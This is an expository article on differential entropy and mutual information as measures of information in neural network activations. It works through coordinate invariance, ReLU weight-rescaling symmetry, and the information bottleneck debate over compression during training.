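# Differential entropy and mutual information as measures of information in neural activations

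## What it means to measure information in activations

Researchers use two quantities from information theory, differential entropy and mutual information, to measure how much information a neural network's activations (its internal signals) hold. Differential entropy extends entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to continuous variables such as activations. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, for instance how much the activations reveal about the picture or sentence that produced them. Changing the units of the activations changes their differential entropy but not their mutual information with the input. This difference is the basis for a strict rule that a study of information inside a network is valid only if it reports mutual information.

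### Activations, layers and hidden states

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes a neural network as a recipe for computing a function out of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its incoming signals, compares the sum with a threshold and passes on a number, which is the neuron's activation for the given input. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has several layers in sequence, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds until the network's output is close to what its builders want.

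A layer of 500 neurons turns each input into a list of 500 activations. This list is the layer's hidden state, and we can picture it as a point in a space with 500 axes, one for each neuron. Most modern language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a transformer carries one vector of activations for every token position, and each layer adds its results to that vector. A text of 200 tokens therefore has 200 hidden states at every layer.

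Measuring information requires a probability distribution. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations, and the randomness comes from the choice of input. When inputs are drawn at random from a dataset and run through the network, the resulting hidden states are samples from a probability distribution. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022) applies this idea to single neurons, treating a neuron's activations over a set of examples as repeated draws of one random variable. The distribution depends on both the network and the dataset. For example, the same network has different distributions at every layer when run on legal contracts and on children's stories, and can hold different amounts of information.

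From here on, X stands for the input and Z for the activation or hidden state that it produces.

### The entropy of a coin and a die

Entropy in this sense goes back to 1948, when the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much information a source of messages produces. For a variable with a countable set of possible values, the answer is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

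where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all values. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, which gives 1 bit. A fair die has six of probability 1/6, which gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Roberts and Yaida explain the formula in terms of surprise. The term −log₂ p(x) measures how surprising an outcome is, so it is larger for rarer outcomes, and entropy is its average. Entropy is also the average number of bits needed to identify the outcome, which is about 2.58 for a roll of a fair die. Identifying a single roll takes a whole number of yes-or-no questions, but Shannon proved that encoding long sequences of rolls together can bring the average per roll arbitrarily close to the entropy, and that no code can have a lower average.

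Shannon showed that entropy is never negative and that, for n possible outcomes, it is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all outcomes are equally likely. He also proved that, up to the choice of unit, entropy is the only formula that meets three modest requirements on a measure of uncertainty. But he gave this proof little weight and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its implications.

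The entropy formula contains only probabilities, so relabeling the die's faces with the numbers 10 to 60, or with six letters, leaves its entropy at 2.58 bits. Differential entropy, which applies to continuous quantities, can change when the values are relabeled.

### Density and differential entropy

An activation Z can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that it equals any exact value is normally zero. A probability density p(z) therefore describes its distribution. The area under this curve over an interval is the probability that Z falls in that interval. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, if Z is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, its density on that interval is 2, because the total area must be 1.

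Differential entropy puts the density where the probabilities stood and an integral where the sum stood:

h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz.

The variable between 0 and 1/2 has density 2, so log₂ p(z) is 1 everywhere on the interval, and the differential entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p(z), is −1 bit. More generally, a uniform variable on an interval of length L has differential entropy log₂ L, which is 1 bit for length 2, zero for length 1 and negative for anything shorter. The zero point is therefore a convention. Shannon identified it as the uniform distribution over one unit of volume.

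Gaussian distributions behave the same way. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has differential entropy log₂(σ√(2πe)), which is about 2.05 bits for σ = 1 and about −1.27 bits for σ = 0.1. A neuron whose activations vary over a narrow range can therefore easily have negative differential entropy. Since identifying a value can't take fewer than zero bits, we can't interpret differential entropy as the number of bits needed to identify a value, as we could with the entropy of the die. The definition for a whole hidden state is the same, with the integral taken over all its dimensions.

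### What happens when the bins shrink

The link between the two entropies comes from binning, which means replacing a continuous value by the interval it falls in. If the bins have width D and D is small, the bin around z has probability of about p(z)·D. Putting this into the discrete formula splits the logarithm into two parts, log₂ p(z) and log₂ D. The first part averages to the differential entropy and the second is a constant, so

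H(binned Z) ≈ h(Z) − log₂ D.

The variable between 0 and 1/2 satisfies this exactly when the bins divide the interval evenly. Bins of width 1/8 cut it into four equally likely pieces, with an entropy of 2 bits, and the formula gives −1 + 3 = 2. Bins of width 1/1024 cut it into 512 pieces, with an entropy of 9 bits, and the formula gives −1 + 10 = 9. Each halving of the bin width adds one bit, so the discrete entropy goes to infinity as the bins shrink, because writing down a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. TU Berlin's *Differential Entropy*, a textbook chapter, lists the belief that it converges to h(Z) as a common mistake. Differential entropy is what remains after subtracting the growing term (3 and 10 in these examples), whose size depends on the unit used to measure D.

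One solution, which Roberts and Yaida suggest, is to set the bin width to the smallest difference that a measurement can distinguish. In a network, this would be the precision with which the computer stores the activations. The entropy is then discrete and cannot be negative. In practice, researchers often choose the bins for convenience. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* sorts activations into discrete ranges to compute an entropy for each neuron, which it uses as a proxy for how varied that neuron's responses are. An entropy computed this way depends on the bin width. If the width is fixed, doubling every activation raises the entropy by about one bit.

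### Shannon's remark on coordinates

The final instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) extends the theory to continuous signals by dividing the continuum into small regions. Shannon notes there that discrete entropy measures randomness in an absolute way, but in the continuous case "the measurement is relative to the coordinate system". Roberts and Yaida give the example of changing units from inches to metres, which shifts the surprise of every outcome, and therefore the entropy, by the same constant.

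Shannon considered continuous entropy as important as the discrete kind, even though its value depends on the choice of coordinates. His reason was that the quantities engineers need, such as channel capacity, are differences between two entropies. A change of coordinates alters both entropies by the same amount, so their difference does not change.

### KL divergence and mutual information

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

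D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. Encoding a fair coin with a code designed for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes 0.74 extra bits per toss. Encoding the biased coin with the fair coin's code takes 0.53, so the order of P and Q matters. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum in the formula. The units cancel because the formula contains a ratio of two densities in the same units.

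Mutual information is a special case. It compares the joint distribution of X and Z with the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

I(X;Z) = D( p(x,z) ‖ p(x)p(z) ).

If X is the roll of a die and Z records only whether the roll was even, then Z reveals 1 bit about X. The uncertainty about the roll falls from 2.58 bits to log₂ 3, or 1.58, once Z is known. The same difference taken from the side of Z, and with differential entropies, gives the form most useful for activations:

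I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X).

Here h(Z|X) is the differential entropy of Z that remains on average when one knows X.

Suppose that X is the result of a fair coin toss and that a noisy neuron's activation Z is uniform between 0 and 1/2 after heads, and between 1/2 and 1 after tails. Over all tosses, Z is uniform on an interval of length 1, so h(Z) = 0. For a known toss, it is uniform on an interval of length 1/2, so h(Z|X) = −1. The mutual information is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, as it should be, because the activation always determines the result of the toss. If the tails interval instead runs from 1/4 to 3/4, half of all activations fall in the overlap, where heads and tails are equally likely. Then h(Z) drops to −1/2, h(Z|X) stays at −1, and the mutual information is half a bit. Although both differential entropies are now negative, their difference still measures how much information the activation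 provides about the toss.

In a deterministic network, the input X fully determines the activations Z, so h(Z|X) is minus infinity. For inputs that vary continuously, the mutual information is then typically infinite, however little the layer seems to preserve. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) studies a stochastic version of the network, with noise added between the layers, as a proxy for the original. This makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on how much noise the researchers add.

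### Why researchers want such a number

Interpretability researchers study a model's internals to find out what it has learned and what produces its behaviour, whereas ordinary testing covers only its outputs. Barez and colleagues list several uses for information measures in this research: tracking how much information a computation preserves, judging how diverse a model's representations are, and estimating how strongly a hidden state encodes a property such as a concept or a label. They add that such measures do not establish causes; a hidden state can contain a fact that the model never uses.

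There is also a practical worry that anyone with access to a model's hidden states could learn things its owner assumed were out of reach. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. A yes or no holds at most one bit, but small classifiers trained on the hidden states could recover nearly everything the researchers tested about the scene, including the colours of background objects that no question had mentioned. The evidence for this leak is the classifiers' accuracy, so the finding needs no estimate of mutual information.

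Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how much information each layer preserves about the input as a long-standing question. They too chose another measure, on the grounds that mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions and that results depend heavily on the estimator, the procedure that computes it from samples. They measure the share of the variance in a layer's own input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. In simple examples with a known true answer, this share ranked cases almost exactly as mutual information did when the decoder was optimal (a rank correlation of 0.97), and less closely when the decoder was restricted.

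### Must a valid study report mutual information?

The case for the strict rule rests on invariance. *NMINE* (2026), a paper on estimating mutual information, states that meaningful information measures should not change with coordinates or units. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists invariance under invertible transformations first among the properties that make mutual information suitable for deep networks. The premise is persuasive because the units of a hidden state are often arbitrary. In many networks, doubling all of a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves every output unchanged, but it raises the differential entropy of a 500-neuron layer by 500 bits.

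Other measures share mutual information's invariance under a change of coordinates, so invariance alone is not a reason to choose it. KL divergence is invariant, and *NMINE* describes an invariant form of continuous entropy, due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which measures the density against a reference that transforms along with it. Reporting mutual information also does not guarantee a sound result. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), binned estimates of mutual information in deterministic networks can reflect how tightly the activations cluster rather than a unique loss of information. A researcher who compares two differential entropies in the same fixed coordinates may be asking about spread, and sensitivity to scale is not a defect for that purpose.

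We therefore have to test the claim that a study of activations is valid only if it reports mutual information against actual studies. For each study, we need to establish which quantity the researchers computed, how a change of coordinates affects it, and whether their conclusion still holds after the change.

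## One noisy neuron in different units and coordinates

Take a neuron that receives a signal X, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3. Its activation Z is the signal plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so Z has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, and the Gaussian formula log₂(σ√(2πe)) gives h(Z) = 3.047 bits. For someone who knows X, only the noise remains uncertain. It has standard deviation 1, so h(Z|X) = 2.047 bits, and the mutual information is

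I(X;Z) = 3.047 − 2.047 = 1 bit.

Shannon solved this case for a noisy communication line. The information that gets through is the entropy of the received signal minus the entropy of the noise. For Gaussian signals, this is ½ log₂((P + N)/N) bits per transmitted value, where P is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. Here that is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Concretely, this means that observing Z halves the standard deviation of an observer's uncertainty about X, from 1.73 to 0.87.

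### Dividing by 1,000

If someone records the same activation in a unit 1,000 times larger, every value shrinks by a factor of 1,000. The standard deviation of Z falls to 0.002 and that of the noise to 0.001. Both differential entropies drop by log₂ 1,000, or 9.966 bits, to −6.919 and −7.919 bits, so they are still 1 bit apart.

The neuron has not changed, and multiplying by 1,000 recovers the old values. But a researcher who reported only h(Z) would record a loss of almost ten bits.

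### The change-of-coordinates formula

Dividing by 1,000 is a special case of an invertible map g, which replaces each activation z by a new value w = g(z). To find the effect on differential entropy, start from the fact that relabeling values does not move any probability. The probability that Z lies in a tiny interval of width dz around z equals the probability that g(Z) lies in the corresponding interval around w, whose width is |g′(z)| dz. The same probability now covers an interval |g′(z)| times as wide, so the new density is the old one divided by that factor:

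p_new(g(z)) = p(z) / |g′(z)|.

Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that each outcome's surprise in the new coordinates is its old surprise plus log₂ |g′(z)|. Averaging this added term over Z gives the change in entropy.

For a hidden state with many dimensions, the Jacobian matrix J takes the place of the derivative. It lists how fast each new coordinate changes with each old one, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map magnifies a small volume. The general formula is

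h(g(Z)) = h(Z) + E[log₂ |det J(Z)|],

where E stands for the average over Z. StatProofBook's *Non-invariance of the differential entropy under change of variables* writes out the multidimensional proof. Shannon's version has a minus sign because it uses the Jacobian of the inverse map.

The formula shows that adding a constant to every activation or rotating the activation space doesn't change differential entropy, because these changes preserve volume. Multiplying all n coordinates by a constant a adds n log₂ |a| bits. Roberts and Yaida point out that a suitable map can give the entropy any value.

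### Cubing the activation

Rescaling stretches every part of the range equally. Cubing does not: the derivative of z³ is 3z², so the map squeezes values near zero together and pulls large values apart. It is still invertible, since every number has exactly one real cube root. (The derivative vanishes at zero, but a single point has no probability and does not affect the average.)

For an activation with standard deviation 2, the average of log₂(3Z²) is 1.752 bits. Cubing the activation therefore raises its entropy from 3.047 to 4.799 bits, and raises its conditional entropy given X by the same amount, from 2.047 to 3.799 bits.

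| Recorded value | Differential entropy | Differential entropy given X | Mutual information with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 3.047 | 2.047 | 1 |
| Z / 1,000 | −6.919 | −7.919 | 1 |
| Z³ | 4.799 | 3.799 | 1 |

Cubing increases h(Z) and h(Z|X) by the same amount, though this is less obvious than with rescaling because the effect of cubing depends on the signal. When X is 0, the activation stays close to zero, where cubing compresses, and the entropy given that signal falls by about 0.25 bits. When X is 3, it rises by about 4.5 bits. But h(Z|X) is an average over all signals, so its increase is the average of log₂(3Z²) over the noise and then over the signals. This equals the average over all activations, which is the increase in h(Z). *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures* (2020) uses this argument to prove that an invertible activation function, such as the sigmoid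 or tanh, leaves a layer's mutual information with its input unchanged.

The agreement depends on the two entropies belonging to the same activation, one with and one without knowledge of X. Two unrelated neurons whose activations are normal with mean zero and standard deviations 2 and 1 also have differential entropies of 3.047 and 2.047 bits. Cubing both activations changes these entropies to 4.799 and 1.799 bits, which widens the gap from 1 bit to 3. Less regular maps can even reverse the order, by stretching the region where one neuron's activations lie and compressing the region where the other's do. Rescaling both activations by the same factor, as in a common change of units, preserves the gap.

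### Why the Jacobian factors cancel

The invariance of mutual information follows from a more general fact about KL divergence. Let p and q be two densities on the same activation space. An invertible map divides both by the same factor |det J(z)| at each point, so their ratio p/q stays the same there. The weight given to each point stays the same too, since the map moves no probability. Hence

∫ p_new(w) log₂ [p_new(w)/q_new(w)] dw = ∫ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)] dz,

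and the divergence is the same in both coordinate systems.

For mutual information, the two densities are the joint density p(x,z) and the product p(x)p(z). If one map changes the coordinates of X and another those of Z, both densities are multiplied by the same two Jacobian factors, which cancel in their ratio. The appendix of *Estimating Mutual Information* gives this proof for smooth, uniquely invertible maps. So the units of the input do not affect I(X;Z) either, and pixel brightness can be stored on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255 without changing it.

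Shannon made the same observation about the ratio in 1948 and added that the integral is more general than the difference of two entropies. The difference can take the meaningless form ∞ − ∞, for example when a signal with n coordinates lies on a surface of fewer than n dimensions. The integral, properly interpreted, always exists, though its value may be infinite.

Invariance also has a disadvantage. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, constructed pairs of small networks that sort inputs into two classes. In one network, all outputs for the first class lie below 1/2 and all outputs for the second lie above it, so a single threshold separates them. In the other, the outputs of the two classes alternate along the line, so separating them requires a more complex rule. The outputs of both networks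 have the same mutual information with the input and with the class. Mutual information doesn't depend on how the values are arranged, so it doesn't reflect that the first network's output is much easier to use. A researcher who wants to know what the next layer can readily extract needs a measure that depends at least partly on coordinates.

### Entropy relative to a reference density

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, based his invariant form of continuous entropy on an objection: nobody had derived differential entropy from anything, since Shannon's argument for the entropy formula covers only discrete distributions. Jaynes instead began with a discrete set of points and let them become ever denser. The points need not be evenly spaced, and a function m(z), the limiting density of discrete points, describes how closely they crowd together around each value z. The discrete entropy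 then contains a term that grows with the number of points, as it does with shrinking bins. Dropping that term leaves

h_m(Z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/m(z)] dz.

If m is a probability density, h_m is minus the KL divergence of p from m, so it is never positive and equals zero when p equals m. A change of coordinates divides p and m by the same factor, so h_m does not change.

If the reference for the noisy neuron is a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the relative entropy of Z is −0.46 bits. Dividing both the activation and the reference by 1,000 leaves this value unchanged. Dividing only the activation changes it to −10.24 bits, so the invariance holds only if the reference is rescaled in the same way as the activation.

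The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference. When the reference has a standard deviation of 4, Z has a higher relative entropy than the noise alone, at −0.46 bits against −1.32. When it has a standard deviation of 1, the order reverses, because the noise matches the reference exactly and scores 0, while Z scores −1.16. Jaynes acknowledged that the "conclusions, evidently, will depend on which measure we adopt". He spent much of the paper looking for principles that would determine the choice, by asking which changes to a problem should make no difference to someone who knows nothing about the answer.

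For a network, one candidate reference is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It adjusts automatically to any invertible linear map of the activations, but not to cubing, because the cube of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. Another candidate is the grid of numbers the computer can store. Roberts and Yaida note that the precision of floating-point numbers, the usual format in deep learning, is relative to the size of the value. Doubling an activation therefore gives another storable number (unless it is too large to store), and the entropy of the stored values doesn't change, as it would with bins of fixed width. Mutual information avoids this choice because its reference, p(x)p(z), comes from the data.

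*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) also rejects differential entropy as a measure of information by itself, but its solution is rate-distortion theory, which gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe a value to within a given tolerance. Describing the neuron's activation with a mean squared error of 1 takes at least 1 bit on average, and reducing the error to 1/100 takes at least 4.32 bits. The researcher has to choose the tolerance and convert it whenever the units change.

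### Doubling the weights of a ReLU layer

The same formula applies when a network's weights, rather than a researcher's choice of units, rescale the activations. In a layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. It then applies the ReLU function to the result, called the pre-activation. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all of the layer's incoming weights and biases doubles every pre-activation, and therefore every output, because ReLU(2a) = 2·ReLU(a). Halving all the outgoing weights cancels this exactly, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before and the network gives the same answer to every input.

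The pre-activations, however, have undergone a rescaling by 2 in 4,096 dimensions. The Jacobian determinant is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so their differential entropy rises by 4,096 bits. Their mutual information with the input is unchanged. (The calculation assumes that the pre-activations have a density in all 4,096 dimensions. In a noiseless layer with more neurons than the input has dimensions, they lie on a thinner surface and have no such density.)

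*Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this symmetry for single neurons as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. If each neuron has its own factor, the differential entropy of the pre-activations changes by the sum of the factors' logarithms. For example, using a factor of 2 for half of the neurons and 1/2 for the other half leaves the entropy unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups all the weight settings connected by such rescalings into one "scale orbit". The entropy takes every possible value along a single orbit, even though all its members represent exactly the same function.

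*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) argues that these degrees of freedom are superfluous and ideally should not affect tools for analysing networks. It notes that the same symmetry had already undermined some measures of how flat a network's error surface is around a solution. The objection is strong when a researcher compares the differential entropies of two separately trained networks, or of two layers, because their scales may not be comparable. It is weaker when the comparison is for one layer of a fixed network on two sets of inputs, because rescaling the weights shifts both entropies by the same 4,096 bits and leaves their difference unchanged.

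### Maps that lose information

The ReLU itself is not invertible. It sends all negative pre-activations to zero, and no later layer can tell them apart. For such maps, mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. In the words of *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the information about X contained in a variable "cannot be increased by processing" it. If W is computed from Z without further access to X, then

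I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

The proof splits the information that Z and W together give about X in two ways. Learning Z first gives I(X;Z), and W then adds nothing because it depends on X only through Z. Learning W first gives I(X;W), and Z then adds I(X;Z|W). The totals must agree, so I(X;W) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|W). The last term is never negative, so I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z). If the map is invertible, the same inequality holds with Z and W swapped, so I(X;W) = I(X;Z). This second proof of invariance does not require the map to be smooth.

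Applying a ReLU to the noisy neuron causes such a loss, reducing the information about the signal from 1 bit to about 0.74. The sign of Z alone gives about 0.49 bits, and its size adds the other 0.51. The ReLU preserves the sign, but it preserves the size only when Z is positive, which is half the time. Half of the outputs are exactly zero, so the output has no density and the differential entropy formula does not apply, but the mutual information is still well defined.

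Differential entropy obeys no such inequality. Doubling the activation is a form of processing, and it raises h by a bit.

In a network whose layers form a simple chain, the data processing inequality implies that information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. In a transformer, the hidden state at a single token position can gain information about the text, because later layers bring in information from other positions. The inequality still holds for the hidden states at all positions taken together.

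### When the noise disappears

These results all assumed some noise. In the example, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 3/s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. It is 1 bit for s = 1, 4.12 bits for s = 0.1 and 10.76 bits for s = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in s adds about 3.32 bits, the information in one decimal digit, without limit. At s = 0 the neuron is deterministic, and I(X;Z) is infinite.

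The mutual information between X and Z is infinite whenever Z has a density and X determines it completely. To show this, we can divide the range of Z into 2ᵏ bins of equal probability. The bin number has an entropy of k bits, and X determines it, so it shares k bits of information with X. Since the bin number is computed from Z, the data processing inequality implies that Z shares at least k bits with X. This holds for every k, so the mutual information has no finite upper bound.

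Amjad and Geiger proved a version for whole networks. The mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input has a continuous component and the activation function is, for example, a sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them). Their theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU. When the inputs fall into separate clusters, a ReLU network can map each cluster to a single point, which makes the information finite.

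Infinite mutual information stays the same under every change of coordinates, but it is also the same whether a layer passed on one pixel of a continuous-valued photograph or the whole picture. This result disrupted a line of research on how information in networks changes during training.

One way to get a finite number is to treat the inputs as discrete. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) did this in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* with digital images, whose pixels take a limited set of values. The discrete entropy of a hidden state given the image is then zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the hidden state. With a finite dataset, however, the answer can be trivial. If 50,000 different images are equally likely and no two produce the same hidden state, the mutual information is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, at every layer.

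Another way is to add noise to the activations, but this makes the result depend on scale again. Suppose the neuron is noiseless, with Z = X, and a researcher adds noise of variance 1 and measures 1 bit. If someone first doubles the neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, the same procedure gives ½ log₂ 13, or 1.85 bits, even though the network computes the same function. This is consistent with the invariance proof, which applies to a change of coordinates after the noise is added. Here the rescaling comes before the noise, so it increases the signal but not the noise.

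Noise that multiplies the activations avoids this problem. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) studies networks with continuous dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor centred on 1. The paper proves that the mutual information between input and hidden layer is then finite for a broad class of smooth activation functions, and cites an earlier proof for the ReLU. Doubling the activations also doubles this noise, so the mutual information stays the same. It still depends on the variance of the random factor, but in these networks that factor is part of the model rather than added for the measurement.

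A further option is to replace mutual information with a quantity designed for noiseless maps. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, proposed conserved differential information, which for a layer Z = f(X) is

C(X, f(X)) = h(f(X)) − E[log₂ J_f(X)].

Here J_f is a generalized Jacobian determinant that also covers maps from many dimensions to fewer. The second term subtracts the entropy the layer gained or lost through stretching. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, the map f(x) = x gives C = 0. The map f(x) = |2x − 1| folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. Its output is also uniform between 0 and 1, with differential entropy 0, but the stretching factor is 2, so C = −1. The missing bit is which half of the interval x came from.

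Cvitkovic and Koliander proved that this quantity has its own data processing inequality. *Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2020) uses the same expression and shows that it does not change under an invertible map of the output. It does depend on the coordinates of the input, since it equals h(X) for an invertible layer. This matters less when every layer receives the same data in the same format. The quantity is also slow to compute. In Cvitkovic and Koliander's experiments, training a network with this term took roughly eight times as long as standard training, even though they computed the Jacobian for only a fraction of the examples.

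## Mutual information between inputs and layers during training

Infinite mutual information in deterministic networks became a problem for a well-known theory of why deep networks work. According to the theory, a network first learns its task and then spends most of its training discarding irrelevant details of the input. The main evidence was a set of falling curves that the researchers presented as the mutual information between the input and each layer. But in the networks they studied, the true mutual information hardly changes during training. The curves showed the entropy of binned activations, which depends on the choice of coordinates much as differential entropy does.

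### The information bottleneck

The theory builds on the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. It compresses a variable X into a summary Z that keeps what is relevant to another variable, Y. The best summary minimizes

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y),

where the number β sets how much the relevant information is worth. If X is a picture of a handwritten digit and Y is the digit, an ideal Z would record which digit it is and nothing about the handwriting.

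Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied this idea to deep networks in 2015, as Spiridonov and colleagues recount. They treated each layer as a summary of the input and used two numbers, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), to plot it as a point in what they called the information plane. As training changes the weights, each layer's point moves through the plane.

### The 2017 experiment

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted such paths in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons with the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Each input consisted of 12 binary values, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns. The network had to sort these patterns into two classes. The correct label followed a slightly noisy rule, so a complete pattern gave 0.99 bits of information about the label.

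To compute the mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. They repeated the training with 50 random sets of starting weights and averaged the paths.

The paths had two phases, usually called fitting and compression. Over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the remaining thousands, their information about the input fell. During compression, the layers mostly kept gaining label information when the training set contained 85% of the patterns, but lost some of it when the set contained only 5%.

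Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, which means learning the training examples without learning the general rule. They attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the error is low, these adjustments are mostly noise, and they argued that the resulting random drift of the weights erases irrelevant details. Extra layers seemed to speed this up. A network with six hidden layers captured all the relevant information at its output within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer had not come close after 10,000.

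### Twelve bits at every layer

With 4,096 equally likely patterns, the entropy of the input is log₂ 4,096, or exactly 12 bits. The tanh function is strictly increasing, so it never maps two different numbers to the same value. The weighted sums before it can in principle merge two patterns, but only for exceptional choices of weights. Even a layer of two neurons almost always assigns a different pair of real numbers to each of the 4,096 patterns. Anyone who knew the hidden state exactly could therefore identify the input, so H(X|Z) = 0 and

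I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = 12 − 0 = 12 bits.

This holds for every hidden layer throughout training, apart from rounding. By the same reasoning, the information about the label is always 0.99 bits. A correct information plane for this experiment would show all the hidden layers at a single point that never moves. If the inputs varied continuously, I(X;Z) would be infinite throughout training, as shown above.

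The computed value moved because the bins merged patterns that the network kept apart. The input determines which bin each activation falls in, so the binned activations have no entropy left once X is known:

I(X; binned Z) = H(binned Z) − 0 = H(binned Z).

The horizontal axis of the 2017 plots therefore showed the discrete entropy of the binned activations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the dispute, concludes that there was nothing to estimate, because the true mutual information was known in advance and did not depend on the network.

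Two groups confirmed this by shrinking the bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision. The mutual information then stayed at 12 bits for most layers. It dropped only in the smallest layers near the output, at the very end of training, when activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, tried several bin widths and obtained very different curves, which approached 12 bits as the bins became finer.

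### One tanh neuron in two coordinate systems

Saxe and colleagues used a single neuron to explain the rise and fall in mutual information. Its input X is standard normal, and its activation is Z = tanh(wX), where w is the weight. With 30 equal-width bins, the binned entropy of Z is about 2.6 bits for w = 0.1, 4.9 bits for w = 1 and 2.0 bits for w = 10. As w grows further, the entropy approaches 1 bit.

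With a small weight, all activations lie close to zero and fall into a few central bins. A larger weight spreads them over the whole range. A very large weight pushes nearly all of them towards −1 or 1, into the two end bins, so the entropy is about one bit. Networks usually start training with small weights that then grow, so a tanh layer tends to go through these stages in order. Throughout, the neuron's function remains invertible and its true mutual information with X remains infinite.

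The tanh function is invertible, so mutual information with the input is the same for the sum wX that enters the function and the activation that leaves it. Saxe and colleagues repeated the measurement with bins of equal width in the incoming sum rather than in the activation. Measured in activation units, these bins are much narrower near −1 and 1, so they separate values that the original bins group together. With the new bins, the single neuron's entropy kept rising as the weight grew, and most layers of the full tanh network no longer showed compression.

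The published finding that training reduces a layer's information about the input depends on the choice of coordinates. For most layers, it holds when activations are measured after the tanh function but not when they are measured before it.

Binned estimates also need not obey the data processing inequality, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave as a reason for using mutual information. The network computes each layer from the exact activations of the layer before, not from the binned ones. The binned estimate of mutual information with the input can therefore be higher for a later layer than for an earlier one, as it was in Saxe and colleagues' test with the alternative bins.

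### ReLU networks and overfitting

Saxe and colleagues also tested the broader claims by training the same network with ReLU neurons in place of tanh. They divided the range between the smallest and largest activations seen during training into 100 equal bins. The mutual information with the input, estimated from these bins, rose steadily in all the ReLU layers. Only the output layer compressed, and it used the sigmoid function, which levels off at both ends as tanh does. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with two other estimators and in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

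Like the original result, the ReLU result describes an entropy measured with chosen bins or added noise, so it doesn't prove that ReLU layers preserve more information than tanh layers. It does show that the two-phase pattern is not a general feature of training, even when measured with the original method.

In other experiments, compression did not predict how well a network generalized. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns overfitted and still compressed. Linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress, whether they generalized well or overfitted badly. Saxe and colleagues also tested the role of random batches by computing each weight update from the entire training set instead. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, so compression does not require the random drift that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed.

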